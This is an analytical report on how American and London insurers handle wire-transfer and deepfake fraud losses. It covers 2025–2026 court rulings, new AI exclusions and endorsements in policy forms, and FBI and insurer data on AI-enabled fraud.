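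The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result in June 2026 in *Blue Compass RV v. Twin City Fire*. Blue Compass, which sells recreational vehicles, was building a new sales centre when it received an email with new bank details that appeared to be from its contractor, SPD Construction. It then sent an invoice payment to the thief. Mealey's' *5th Circuit* (2026) gives the amount as $1,251,068.34. Twin City, part of the Hartford group, paid the $100,000 limit under its deception fraud clause. Other crime clauses in the policy had $2 million limits, but an exclusion kept deception fraud out of them.

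Blue Compass therefore had to argue that this was not deception fraud as the policy defined it. According to Property Insurance Coverage Law (2026), a policyholder lawyer's blog, the exclusion applied if the thief had posed as a vendor, meaning a business that sold the company "goods or services". Blue Compass said that SPD sold it neither, because SPD was putting up a building, which is an improvement to land. The court held that construction is a service because it is labour for someone else's benefit. Blue Compass recovered about 8% of its money. Bloomberg Law's *Hartford Insurer Beats RV Company's Appeal Over Transfer Fraud* (2026) reports that the opinion is unpublished.

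The blog calls the argument creative and "not silly". Most claimants need the impostor to have posed as someone on the policy's list, but Blue Compass needed the opposite. The company in the Teams claim could make the same argument with better facts, since the law firm was invented and couldn't have been a vendor. Even if the argument avoided the exclusion, the loss would still have to fit the rewritten computer fraud clause.

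### The receiver's $4 million

The largest of the 2026 rulings went against the Office of the Special Deputy Receiver, an Illinois non-profit that manages the estates of insolvent insurance companies. According to its *Brief and Required Short Appendix of Appellant* (2025), thieves tricked its chief financial officer into entering a password on a fake login page in June 2021. They changed the officer's inbox rules to read and divert replies, then emailed the officer's subordinates, ordering them to fund new investments. The staff sent eight wires totalling $6,849,228 to banks in Asia. The office recovered $2,870,500 and lost about $3.98 million.

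The office had a financial institution bond from Hartford, a type of crime cover for financial businesses, with several riders (endorsements). Rider 13 covered loss "resulting directly from" a fraudulent entry or change of data in the office's computer system. Rider 17 covered fraudulent emailed instructions, up to $250,000, but only if they appeared to come from a customer or someone acting for one. The office claimed under Rider 13, not Rider 17. Hartford refused the claim because Rider 17 also excluded from the bond any loss resulting "directly or indirectly" from a transfer in reliance on "a fraudulent instruction sent to the Insured through electronic mail", except where Rider 17's own cover applied.

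The case depended on the words "sent to the Insured". The office argued that the thieves' messages were not sent to it because they went from one of its own accounts to another. It added that Hartford's rider on faxes expressly mentioned messages from another of the insured's offices, while the email rider did not. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in June 2026. *Seventh Circuit backs Hartford in $4 million fraud dispute* (Santiago, 2026) quotes the court's view that the exclusion was "limited to the subset of messages sent to one particular recipient, OSD". Because the recipients were the office's employees, it did not matter who had sent the emails or from which account.

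The office also argued that this reading took away the computer fraud cover it had paid for. According to Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered*, the court answered that Rider 13 still covered computer fraud that didn't rely on an emailed instruction. The court accepted that the exclusion was wider than Rider 17's cover and found this "neither unusual nor a reason to rewrite the contract".

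The bond used "directly" in its coverage clause and "directly or indirectly" in its exclusion. A policyholder that proves the fraud directly caused its loss is therefore still denied coverage if an emailed instruction played any part, as one does in most of these frauds.

The trial judge had taken a view of causation more favourable to policyholders in the office's dispute with another insurer, HSB Specialty. HSB had accepted the claim under its cyber policy's social engineering clause, which had a $250,000 sublimit, but refused it under the computer fraud clause. It argued that employees had caused the loss. According to Insurance Law Alert's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses Arising Out Of Cyber-Crime* (2025), the judge let the computer fraud claim go ahead because fewer steps and less time separated the hack from the loss than in the cases HSB cited, and because a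 computer crime need not be the only cause of a loss. Even on a strict test, the judge thought each fraudulent email could itself count as a computer crime, with the wire transfer as a direct response to it.

No appeals court reviewed that view of causation. Hartford Fire Insurance Company (2026) told the Seventh Circuit in its brief that the office's claims against HSB had "since been resolved" and that neither side had argued in the trial court whether Rider 13 applied. The Seventh Circuit decided the case on the exclusion alone. The trial judge's reasoning therefore still stands, but only as an early ruling on another insurer's policy.

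Hartford also defended its conditions in its brief by arguing that they would lead many policyholders to set up procedures against this kind of fraud. That argument is weak for this policyholder, because Rider 17's checks applied to instructions from customers and the office says it has no customers in the usual sense. The checks therefore gave it no particular reason to verify emails from its own finance chief. It did have a reason if anybody there understood before June 2021 that the office would bear the whole loss. Property Insurance Coverage Law compares the cover to Swiss cheese and argues that Hartford should explain the gap when it sells the bond.

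### New clients, split payments and late notice

In *Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino v. Spinnaker*, the Mississippi law firm's cyber insurers owed it nothing (Insurance Law Alert, *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy For Law Firm Defrauded By Imposter*, 2026). In May 2024, somebody claiming to be David Casteel of Brooks Machinery hired the firm to collect a debt. The firm received a cheque for $158,850, apparently from the debtor. It kept its $425 fee and wired the remaining $158,425 to the supposed client before the cheque bounced.

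The law firm's cyber policy covered instructions from an impostor posing as someone who exchanged goods or services with the firm for a fee, or had a contract to do so. A federal judge dismissed the claim in March 2026 because the real Casteel had never been the firm's client. The ruling follows from the wording, but the cover is an odd fit for a law firm, because a firm can check an existing client's instructions by calling a number on file but has no such number for a new client. Criminals had already used the same scheme, with a fake client and a bad cheque, against the law firm in the Connecticut ruling that the *Apache* court discussed.

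National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026) reports that the builder in *Perry & Perry Builders v. Cowbell Cyber* paid two fake invoices less than a minute apart, for $601,866.25 and $272,997.45. The insurers paid one $250,000 limit, and Perry sued for a second, which would still have left it about $375,000 short. The judge refused to let the number of claims depend on Perry's "own bookkeeping choices". An endorsement also capped all cyber-crime losses at $250,000, so Perry could not have recovered more even if the payments had counted as two claims.

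Darwick and Elman (2026), in *White and Williams LLP Secures Trio of Cyber Coverage Wins*, describe a third ruling from the same month, in which a judge rejected an Ohio title company's claim because it had notified its insurer too late. A thief posing as one of the company's employees had emailed homebuyers false instructions for paying the balance of the purchase price, and the buyers wired the money. The company learned of this in the winter of 2023 but did not tell its insurer until a buyer sued in the autumn of 2024. Darwick and Elman's firm represented the insurers in all three cases, and the article covers only its wins.

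Policyholders' suits sometimes survive a motion to dismiss. In June 2025 a federal court in Nebraska refused to dismiss a claim by Panorama Point Partners, a private equity manager that had been negotiating with a supposed Swiss investment group. *Nebraska Court Declines To Dismiss Coverage Suit Stemming From Cyber Theft* (Insurance Law Alert, 2025) reports that the judge found the policy's definition of "loss" ambiguous. The ruling let the suit continue but did not establish that the insurer owed anything.

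### Claims that never reach a judge

These rulings are a poor guide to how often insurers pay, because lawsuits over-represent losses far above the sublimit. Axis, Travelers, Twin City and Perry's insurers had all accepted the claim under the low-limit clause, and their policyholders sued for the rest. A company whose loss fits within its sublimit has much less reason to sue, and if its insurer pays, the payment won't appear in a court opinion.

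Some disputes settle before the courts finish ruling on them. The receiver and HSB, for example, settled before an appeals court could decide whether a hacked executive's emails "directly" cause a loss. When a policy sends disputes to arbitration, the hearing is usually private and the decision binds only the parties. The rulings also don't show how many companies accepted a refusal because a lawsuit would have cost more than the claim was worth.

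### What a deepfake would change

None of the rulings above involved a deepfake. The thieves relied on emails, and nothing in the *Apache* or *Medidata* opinions suggests that the callers used anything other than their own voices. Property Insurance Coverage Law lists whether a policy covers deepfake voice instructions among the questions companies should ask before a loss. The rulings still give some idea of which arguments would be stronger in a deepfake case.

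Under older policy wording, a deepfake makes it easier for the policyholder to argue that a computer caused the loss. The Fifth Circuit could treat the email in *Apache* as incidental because an ordinary letter would have worked as well. A cloned face can't exist without a computer, so it is harder to describe the computer as only a means of communication. The insurer would still argue, as in *Pestmaster*, that the company authorised the transfer, and the employee's decision would still come between the call and the loss. A single video call that led to a same-day payment would look more like *Medidata* than *Apache*.

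A deepfake video call may not meet a policy's requirement of a fraudulent entry of data. Medidata won because code in the emails made its email system show a false sender. Someone who joins a Teams meeting with a synthetic face may not have altered the company's system, since Teams shows whatever video it receives. The insurer would compare this to *Universal American*, where the content was false but the system worked normally. The company would reply that an outsider's fake video, shown under a false name, is closer to Medidata's fake sender than to a bill from a doctor authorized to submit bills. The company's comparison seems better, though a court could go either way. The company would have a weaker case if a cloned voice came over an ordinary phone line, because the call might not touch its computers.

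Newer policy wording makes most of this irrelevant. Under a definition like the one in *SJ Computers*, the low limit applies however the thief produced the instruction.

A deepfake could matter more under an exclusion like Hartford's, which applies only to email. The Office of the Special Deputy Receiver argued that if the same thieves had used internal chat, the exclusion would not have applied. It also asked which rider would apply to a voice message attached to an email. Hartford called these hypotheticals irrelevant, and the court did not have to answer them. The bond had another rider for fraudulent telephone instructions in an employee's supposed voice, which might have covered a phone call with a clone of the finance chief's voice, subject to its terms. Thieves often combine voice and email. If a cloned voice gives the order and an email supplies the account number, Hartford could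 argue that the staff relied on an emailed instruction, and the words "directly or indirectly" would support that argument.

Deepfakes also make it easier to pose as a real person, which could help policyholders when a policy lists the people whose impersonation it covers, as in *Gore* and *Blue Compass*. A thief who can convincingly imitate an actual client or supplier has less need to invent one, and Gore's policy covered impersonation of an existing client. But the loss then also falls clearly within the deception clause, so its cap applies.

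A realistic fake does little to help the insurance claim of a company that skipped a required check. It helps show that the employee acted in good faith, which many clauses require. But Apache's employee also acted in good faith, and the court still observed that calling the supplier's existing number would have stopped the fraud.

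## AI exclusions and AI endorsements in published forms

Silent AI cover ends when an insurer writes AI into the contract, and American insurers have been doing that quickly since 2025. Some of the new clauses remove cover and others confirm it. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, finds that removal is more common. But insurers have mostly added the exclusions to policies that never covered stolen money.

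### Why insurers want to end silent AI cover

An underwriter who ignores AI when setting a premium covers the AI risk without charging for it. Insurers learned this from cyberattacks, which many older property and liability policies did not mention. Policyholders claimed under those policies, and after years of disputes insurers excluded cyber losses from them and sold separate cyber cover. In *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, Maschke, Nelson and Simek expect AI to follow the same path, though the exclusions are arriving faster and their wording is less precise.

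Insurers also worry that one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning AI agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once.

Deepfake fraud is a different kind of risk because thieves have to deceive each victim separately, a sublimit usually caps the loss, and a fault in the thieves' voice-cloning software would make companies safer. Cheap tools could still increase fraud everywhere, but an insurer can respond at the next renewal by raising the price or lowering the sublimit. An insurer can therefore reasonably exclude AI from its liability policies while still covering deepfake fraud in its crime policies.

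### The ISO generative AI exclusions

ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. They amend commercial general liability policies, which American businesses buy to cover claims by other people. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some invasions of privacy.

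The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover under both Coverage A and Coverage B for harm arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes it only under Coverage B. CG 35 08 amends a separate form for products and completed work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes coverage for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model", trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses", and gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples. Form CG 35 08 uses the same definition. Verisk took the definition from government sources and from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General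 Liability Exclusions for Generative AI*, a guide from Big "I", an association of American insurance agents.

Voice-cloning programs and ordinary chatbots both meet this definition. The exclusion doesn't specify who must have used the AI, so read literally, it applies to harm from a stranger's deepfake as well as from the company's own software.

The phrase "arising out of" widens the exclusion further. American courts usually read those words as requiring only some causal connection, a much looser standard than the "resulting directly from" wording that defeated Apache's computer fraud claim. *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the large broker Gallagher, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. If a contractor uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional building, and a mistake in that estimate later causes an injury, the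 insurer could refuse the whole claim.

The insurer wouldn't necessarily win. Courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, and some states' courts require a closer causal link to apply an exclusion than to find coverage. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects insurers and policyholders to fight over the new exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in complex insurance disputes, said there was no leading case yet on how courts will interpret them (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

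All three forms are optional, so each insurer decides whether to attach them and to which policies. McMullin expects some version to appear in most lines of insurance, but points out that a harsh exclusion makes a policy harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra and keep the risk.

These forms do not affect a claim like the Teams one, in which the company lost its own money. Even if the money had belonged to a client who then sued, a wire transfer normally involves no bodily injury, damage to physical property or libel, so a general liability policy would not have paid before the exclusion either. Some businesses buy a package policy with both liability and crime sections. CG 40 48 modifies only the general liability section, so its presence in a package is no evidence that the crime section has changed.

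The exclusions can still apply to some deepfake losses. If a company's advertising agency uses AI to put a celebrity's face in a commercial and the celebrity sues, the company might claim under Coverage B, but either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could exclude the claim. Analysts at Insuraviews, a firm that tracks insurance filings, attribute the new focus on Coverage B partly to deepfakes, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

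### Berkley's absolute exclusion

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it is intended for three kinds of liability insurance: directors and officers (D&O), which covers claims against a company's leaders; errors and omissions (E&O), which covers claims over professional mistakes; and fiduciary, which covers claims against the people who run employee benefit plans.

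Berkley's exclusion applies to claims arising out of the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone at all, whether proven or only alleged. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation by a lawyer at the London firm DAC Beachcroft, reproduces a long exclusion that matches Berkley's. Its items include an insured's "failure to identify or detect content or communications" that a third party created with AI, and inadequate training or procedures relating to AI.

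Those two items describe a company that fell for a deepfake. If a listed company loses $26 million on a fake video call and its shareholders sue the directors for weak payment controls, a D&O insurer with this exclusion could refuse to pay for the directors' defence. An E&O insurer could likewise refuse to pay if an agent wires a client's deposit to a caller with a cloned voice and the client sues.

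The Berkley exclusion applies only to loss "on account of any Claim made against any Insured". When a company asks its crime insurer to replace its own stolen money, nobody has made a claim against it, so the exclusion could leave the crime claim intact but remove cover for the lawsuits that follow. Chubb says on its website that a single AI incident often triggers cyber, crime, D&O and other policies at once. A company that checks only its crime policy could miss the lack of cover for lawsuits.

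Other insurers have written narrower exclusions. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote one that bars coverage for claims involving the "actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence by the insured". The two lawyers, who represent policyholders, call this very broad, and it is for a company that uses AI all day. For a fraud victim, though, the words "by the insured" matter more than the definition of AI, because a thief's deepfake is not the insured's use of AI and wouldn't trigger the exclusion.

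Some insurers' filings define AI poorly. Reuters (2025) found that Frederick Mutual had filed an exclusion defining AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content that an AI tool produces. Such unclear wording can help the policyholder, though perhaps only after a lawsuit.

### How far the exclusions have spread

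Trades Coverage, an insurance agency and online marketplace, reviewed state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The most quoted number from the review is the 2,369 exclusions already in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

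A few weeks later Rosanes (2026) used the figure again in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The figure counts filing records, not commercial general liability (CGL) policies as the headline states. American states generally require licensed insurers to file their policy forms with a regulator. A record in force shows that an insurer may use a form in that state, but not how many policies include it, if any. An insurer that files one form across the country also adds a record in every state, so the number of insurers involved is much smaller than 2,369.

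By April 2026, the large insurers Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to adopt the ISO forms or their own equivalents. Insuraviews reviewed more than 40,000 forms of every kind filed between 1 January and 21 April and found that seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the AI exclusion filings, with Liberty Mutual and AXA alone accounting for almost 28%. About 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a company's ordinary liability insurance runs out.

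Regulators have rarely rejected these filings. Insuraviews put the approval rate above 41% and the rejection rate below 1%, and the rest were presumably still pending. Regulators who objected cited overly broad language, missing definitions of generative AI or conflicts with new state AI laws.

Filing a form costs little, and insurers have reasons to file before they need it. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may use only for its riskiest customers, or never. In some states filing also starts a waiting period, after which the insurer may use the form unless the regulator has objected. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo had a commercial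 interest in that prediction because it sells insurance for the losses that the forms exclude.

Of the 4,078 records in the Trades Coverage review, 3,955 concerned general liability, umbrella and excess, commercial package, small-business package, and E&O policies. The other 123, about 3%, concerned every other kind of insurance, so crime and cyber exclusions would be a small part of the total even if they made up all 123, which is very unlikely.

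Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that licensed insurers decline, generally don't have to file their forms. They write much of the cyber insurance in the United States, so a count of filed forms could miss a cyber exclusion that thousands of companies have in their policies.

### Whether insurers stopped covering deepfake fraud

The published wordings don't show AI exclusions outpacing AI cover in insurance for stolen funds, although the 2026 trade press could easily give the impression that insurers no longer covered deepfake fraud. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports the view of Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. According to the headline, most companies don't know they have lost cover. This may be a fair description of liability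 insurance.

The best evidence for an AI exclusion in crime insurance is that Maschke and colleagues list crime coverage among the lines "beginning to include sweeping AI exclusions". However, they quote no crime policy, and Berkley wrote the wording they do quote, on the "use, deployment, or development" of AI, for liability insurance. A crime insurer could have written its own version, and a buyer should look for one, but the list alone is weak evidence that crime insurers have withdrawn coverage.

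An AI exclusion in a crime policy would also be awkward to apply, because the insurer would have to show that an unidentified thief had used AI. This is hard to prove for an email, which a person could have written. It would be much easier for a video call, because the victim would probably have said in its claim that the caller was a deepfake. A victim might then do better to describe the caller only as an impostor, which is all that most social engineering clauses require.

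Hinton (2026) reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that AXA XL, AXA's business insurance arm, listed deepfake payment fraud first among four kinds of AI loss that involve different policies. AXA XL did not say which policy should pay for each. So insurers still treat such fraud as potentially covered, but companies have little public guidance on which policy to claim under.

### The Beazley and QBE caps

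The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that insurers were capping AI losses in cyber policies, naming QBE and Beazley. This is closer to the claim because some cyber policies cover stolen funds, but the details make the story much less alarming for a fraud victim.

QBE's cap applies to "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into an AI model a company pays for and run up charges at its expense. According to Life Insurance International, which summarised the report, a QBE cyber policy with a limit of up to $5 million would pay about $250,000 for this. Beazley's draft terms capped losses from AI-related breaches of regulations. Beazley said it was still developing the terms and had not put them in any live policy. Neither cap concerned payments employees make to impostors.

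(The summary also says that the caps hold payouts to roughly 10% of the policy's value. But $250,000 is 5% of $5 million, so the 10% must be a loose figure or refer to smaller policies.)

QBE also limits cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act to 2.5% of the policy limit, according to Tom's Hardware. On a $5 million policy, that is $125,000. A company is unlikely to be fined under the Act for being deceived by a thief.

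Brokers and lawyers for policyholders worried that insurers might later extend the caps to other AI losses. Assured (2026), a British broker, replied that the caps add cover, because most cyber policies did not expressly cover LLMjacking before. It also said that an ordinary cyber loss caused by an AI-related incident still falls under the main policy, and that it knew of no insurer that had denied a cyber claim because AI was involved. Brokers have an interest in reassuring customers, though QBE told the Financial Times much the same.

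I give Assured's last point only modest weight, because an insurer seldom needs to mention AI to refuse a deepfake claim. It can argue that the impostor wasn't on the list of people covered, that nobody called back a number on file, or that there was no security failure. The ordinary sublimit for social engineering is still the cap most likely to hurt a fraud victim.

Fenwick's warning about "quiet" erosion is therefore more useful for fraud cover than the counts of exclusions. Fenwick advises policyholders to read definitions, application questions and conditions together, because an insurer can narrow its cover for AI losses without adding a labelled AI exclusion. The Travelers definition that requires "a natural person" to do the impersonating could have this effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

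### Endorsements that add or confirm cover

Insurers have been excluding AI from liability policies while adding clauses to cyber and crime policies to confirm that they cover AI-enabled attacks. The trade calls this "affirmative" cover. John Farley, a broker quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Fake Buffett, Real Reputation Risk*, said that cyber policies typically cover deepfake social engineering and that the new endorsements only clarify this. He overstates how common this cover is, since many standard cyber policies exclude social engineering or require a break-in to a computer system.

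Coalition was early to cover AI-related losses explicitly, adding an Affirmative AI Endorsement to its US surplus lines and Canadian cyber policies in March 2024. The endorsement treats a failure of computer security caused by AI as a security failure under the policy, and it extends funds transfer fraud cover to fraudulent instructions that thieves send using deepfakes (Coalition, 2024).

The second change matters for a company like the one in the Teams claim because it answers the objection that a video call isn't the kind of "instruction" the policy covers. The first change is less useful because the fake chief executive deceived an employee and didn't breach the company's computer security. A wider trigger doesn't raise the sublimit or remove a verification condition unless the endorsement changes those too.

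Coalition's Deepfake Response Endorsement of December 2025 deals with damage to reputation and doesn't replace stolen money. According to CFOtech, its services include a forensics firm's written report on the suspected deepfake and a public relations firm's advice on what to say. Coalition's chief underwriting officer, Tiago Henriques, describes the intended customer as a business that does everything right, including ignoring "fraudulent funds transfer requests", and is still harmed by a deepfake (Coalition, 2025).

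If its terms allow, the endorsement could still help a fraud victim indirectly, because the company could use the forensic report to help prove to its crime insurer that the person on the call was an impostor.

Chubb has filed AI exclusions for liability insurance, but its social engineering endorsement includes deepfakes. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover certain AI-related incidents under cyber insurance, but not events that could cause "widespread" losses at the same time. This limit fits Kalinich's worry about a thousand simultaneous losses, and an impostor's fraud on one company would not normally fall under it.

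The deepfake cover that BOXX added in July 2026 is part of the same trend. It matters to buyers whether the deepfake clause covers money an employee sends willingly or only the costs of responding to a fake, since Coalition sells the two separately.

Beazley followed in September 2026 with an "AI Clarifying Endorsement" for its cyber policy. Rosanes's *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (2026) explains that it deals with attackers' use of AI and leaves open questions about the customer's own use. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) reports Beazley's claim that the endorsement will give clients peace of mind about AI-related cyberattacks.

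How much such a clause helps a fraud victim depends on the rest of the policy. If it only confirms that an attacker's use of AI makes no difference to coverage, it protects a company whose policy already covers fraudulent transfers. It does not add that cover to a policy that lacks it, or raise a $100,000 sublimit.

About a week later Beazley announced separate provisions for companies' own use of AI. According to Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026), these cover allegations that a company's AI broke a regulation, and earnings lost when the company has to shut down an AI system. Beazley's draft caps in April dealt with the first kind of loss, so a buyer should check whether the cover for it has a low limit.

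Fenwick points out that an endorsement that expressly covers particular AI losses may narrow protection to those losses. If a policy names deepfake video and audio, an insurer might argue that it does not cover a fraud in which an AI agent conducted the whole conversation by text. Before the endorsement, a general clause about impostors might have covered that fraud without dispute. A company can avoid the problem by asking for words such as "including but not limited to". An insurer that means only to clarify gives up little by agreeing.

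### The London market

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which many separate insurers take on risks, including a good deal of American business. Its insurers' trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association, publishes model clauses that members may use. Hopkins presented the absolute exclusion to the association's wordings forum on 21 April 2026 as an example of what insurers were writing, alongside endorsements, standalone AI policies and other responses. The slides don't present it as a Lloyd's model clause, so they are not evidence that the London market has adopted Berkley's approach.

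The slides also contain a specimen definition of AI that is much wider than ISO's. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". An email filter that uses machine learning to predict which messages are fraudulent would probably qualify. An absolute exclusion also removes claims arising from AI products that an insured uses. If a policy combined this exclusion with the definition, a liability insurer could make the odd argument that it need not defend a company against a client's lawsuit because the company's own filter had let the thief's email through.

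Hopkins suggests questions for insurers to ask applicants, such as who checks an AI system's output, what training its users get and whether clients have agreed to the use of their confidential data. The questions are all about the applicant's own AI, and none covers how the company would check an order from a chief executive on a video call.

The association's research has a similar focus. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, three lawyers at Slaughter and May, discuss its report on generative AI and E&O insurance. They explain that an AI tool may repeat the same mistake many times, and it is unclear whether the insurer should treat the results as one claim with one limit or as many claims, each with its own limit. This is a much bigger problem for a firm whose own AI gives bad advice than for the victim of a single fake call.

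Daniel Winn, a broker at Jensten London Markets, said in Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that some London cyber insurers give express AI cover up to the policy's full limit, while one or two cap it at around £250,000. He said the insurers' main concern was employees putting sensitive data into public chatbots.

British insurers don't file their commercial policy forms with a regulator for approval, so nobody can count London exclusions the way Trades Coverage counted American ones. Most public information comes from accounts like Winn's, and a London crime insurer could add an AI exclusion at renewal without anyone outside the deal knowing.

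## What loss data show about AI-enabled fraud

Insurers now name deepfakes in their policies, but nobody has a reliable figure for what deepfake fraud costs. The FBI counts complaints that mention AI, insurers count claims, survey firms count organisations that say they were attacked, and prosecutors total the losses they attribute to particular defendants. The resulting figures differ so much that the problem can look enormous or trivial depending on which one is used.

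### The FBI's $893 million

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime, mainly from Americans. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The report tracks AI for the first time. The center tagged 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total losses.

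Company insurance would not cover most of that $893 million, because investment scams, which mostly target private individuals, account for $632 million of it. The FBI describes scammers using AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-tagged losses. About three quarters of the money involved cryptocurrency, which ISO's crime form excludes even when the victim is a company.

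| Type of crime | AI-tagged complaints | AI-tagged losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| All crime | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise (BEC) is the category closest to what a crime policy covers. The centre tagged 135 of its 24,768 BEC complaints as AI-related. Losses in those complaints came to $30.3 million, or 3.4% of the total for all AI-related complaints. The $30.3 million includes some losses that company insurance wouldn't cover, because the centre also accepts BEC complaints from people who lost their own money.

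The crime types listed in the FBI's AI tables add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses, which leaves roughly 8,900 complaints and $95 million under no crime type. The tables for all crime have a similar gap. Even if all the unclassified AI losses came from BEC, AI-tagged BEC losses would be about $125 million, still only 4% of all BEC losses.

The larger problem is that the tag depends on what victims notice and choose to report. The FBI applies it when "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A finance clerk who obeyed a well-written email from a fake supplier has no reason to mention AI, even if a chatbot wrote the email. The tag can also overcount, because someone who lost their savings to a fake "AI trading platform" would presumably mention AI even if the scammers used none.

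The FBI thinks undercounting is the bigger error. Investment scams cost victims more than $8 billion overall, compared with $632 million for those with a reported AI link, and the FBI concludes from this that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the two figures, because the same gap would exist if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

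AI-tagged BEC losses averaged about $224,000 per complaint, against $122,000 for the rest. With only 135 AI-tagged complaints, a few multimillion-dollar losses could produce the whole difference. Companies that lose a lot also investigate more thoroughly, so they are more likely to find out that the caller was a deepfake. That would raise the AI-tagged average even if deepfakes didn't persuade people to send more money.

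### Insurance claims

Insurers have better fraud records than the police in some ways. A company that is too embarrassed to report a fraud to the police may still file a claim to recover its money. Insurers also know how many customers they have, so they can calculate a claim rate. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines the two standard measures as frequency, the number of claims per policy, and severity, the average cost per claim.

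Coalition publishes unusually detailed figures, drawn from more than 100,000 policyholders in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. It records a BEC claim when a criminal gets into an email inbox, and it records stolen payments separately as funds transfer fraud. The FBI combines the two, and its definition of BEC also covers criminals who use phone numbers or virtual meeting software to get an unauthorised transfer. The FBI would therefore count the Teams call with the fake chief executive as BEC. Coalition would probably count it only as funds transfer fraud, since its account of the case doesn't mention a hijacked inbox.

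Coalition (2026) reports that the average loss in 2025 was $27,000 for BEC claims and $141,000 for funds transfer claims. The FBI's average for BEC, about $123,000, is much closer to the second figure. Anyone who compares the two BEC averages will wrongly conclude that insured companies lose about a fifth as much.

Among Coalition's customers, business email compromise (BEC) claims became 15% more frequent in 2025, while funds transfer claims became 18% less frequent and their average loss fell by 14%. Together, the last two changes reduced the cost of funds transfer fraud per policyholder by about 30%. This makes it unlikely that deepfakes were causing a wave of stolen payments among these customers that year.

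These claims are rare. Risk & Insurance reports a frequency of 0.47% for business email compromise (BEC), which made up 31% of all claims. Funds transfer fraud made up 27%, so its frequency must have been about 0.41%, or one claim for every 240 policies. The combined rate barely changed, from about 0.91% in 2024 to 0.88% in 2025. One reason to combine the two categories is that about half of the transfer frauds started with a BEC.

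Woods, Coalition's economist, says the frequency of cyber claims was relatively stable from 2022 through 2025, with business email compromise (BEC) emerging as the exception. BEC claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising into 2026. Woods thinks AI has its greatest immediate effect where criminals can automate methods they already use, such as breaking into inboxes.

The claims data are consistent with this theory but don't prove it. If AI makes small companies worth attacking, there should be more BEC claims with a lower average loss, as there were in 2025, when the average fell by 28%. But faster detection would also reduce the average loss, and Coalition credits policyholders with limiting the damage better. The best example in Woods's article is EvilTokens, a service that sells AI-assisted phishing to other criminals. It emerged in February 2026, after BEC claims had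 already jumped, so it can't explain the start of the rise, though it might explain why the increase continued.

Coalition estimates that only about 2% of its claims involve advanced use of AI, which is a stronger reason to doubt that deepfakes drive its numbers. Its frequency figures imply roughly 1,500 claims a year per 100,000 policies, of which about 30 would involve advanced use of AI. Even if that number doubled, the increase would be too small to show up in the yearly totals.

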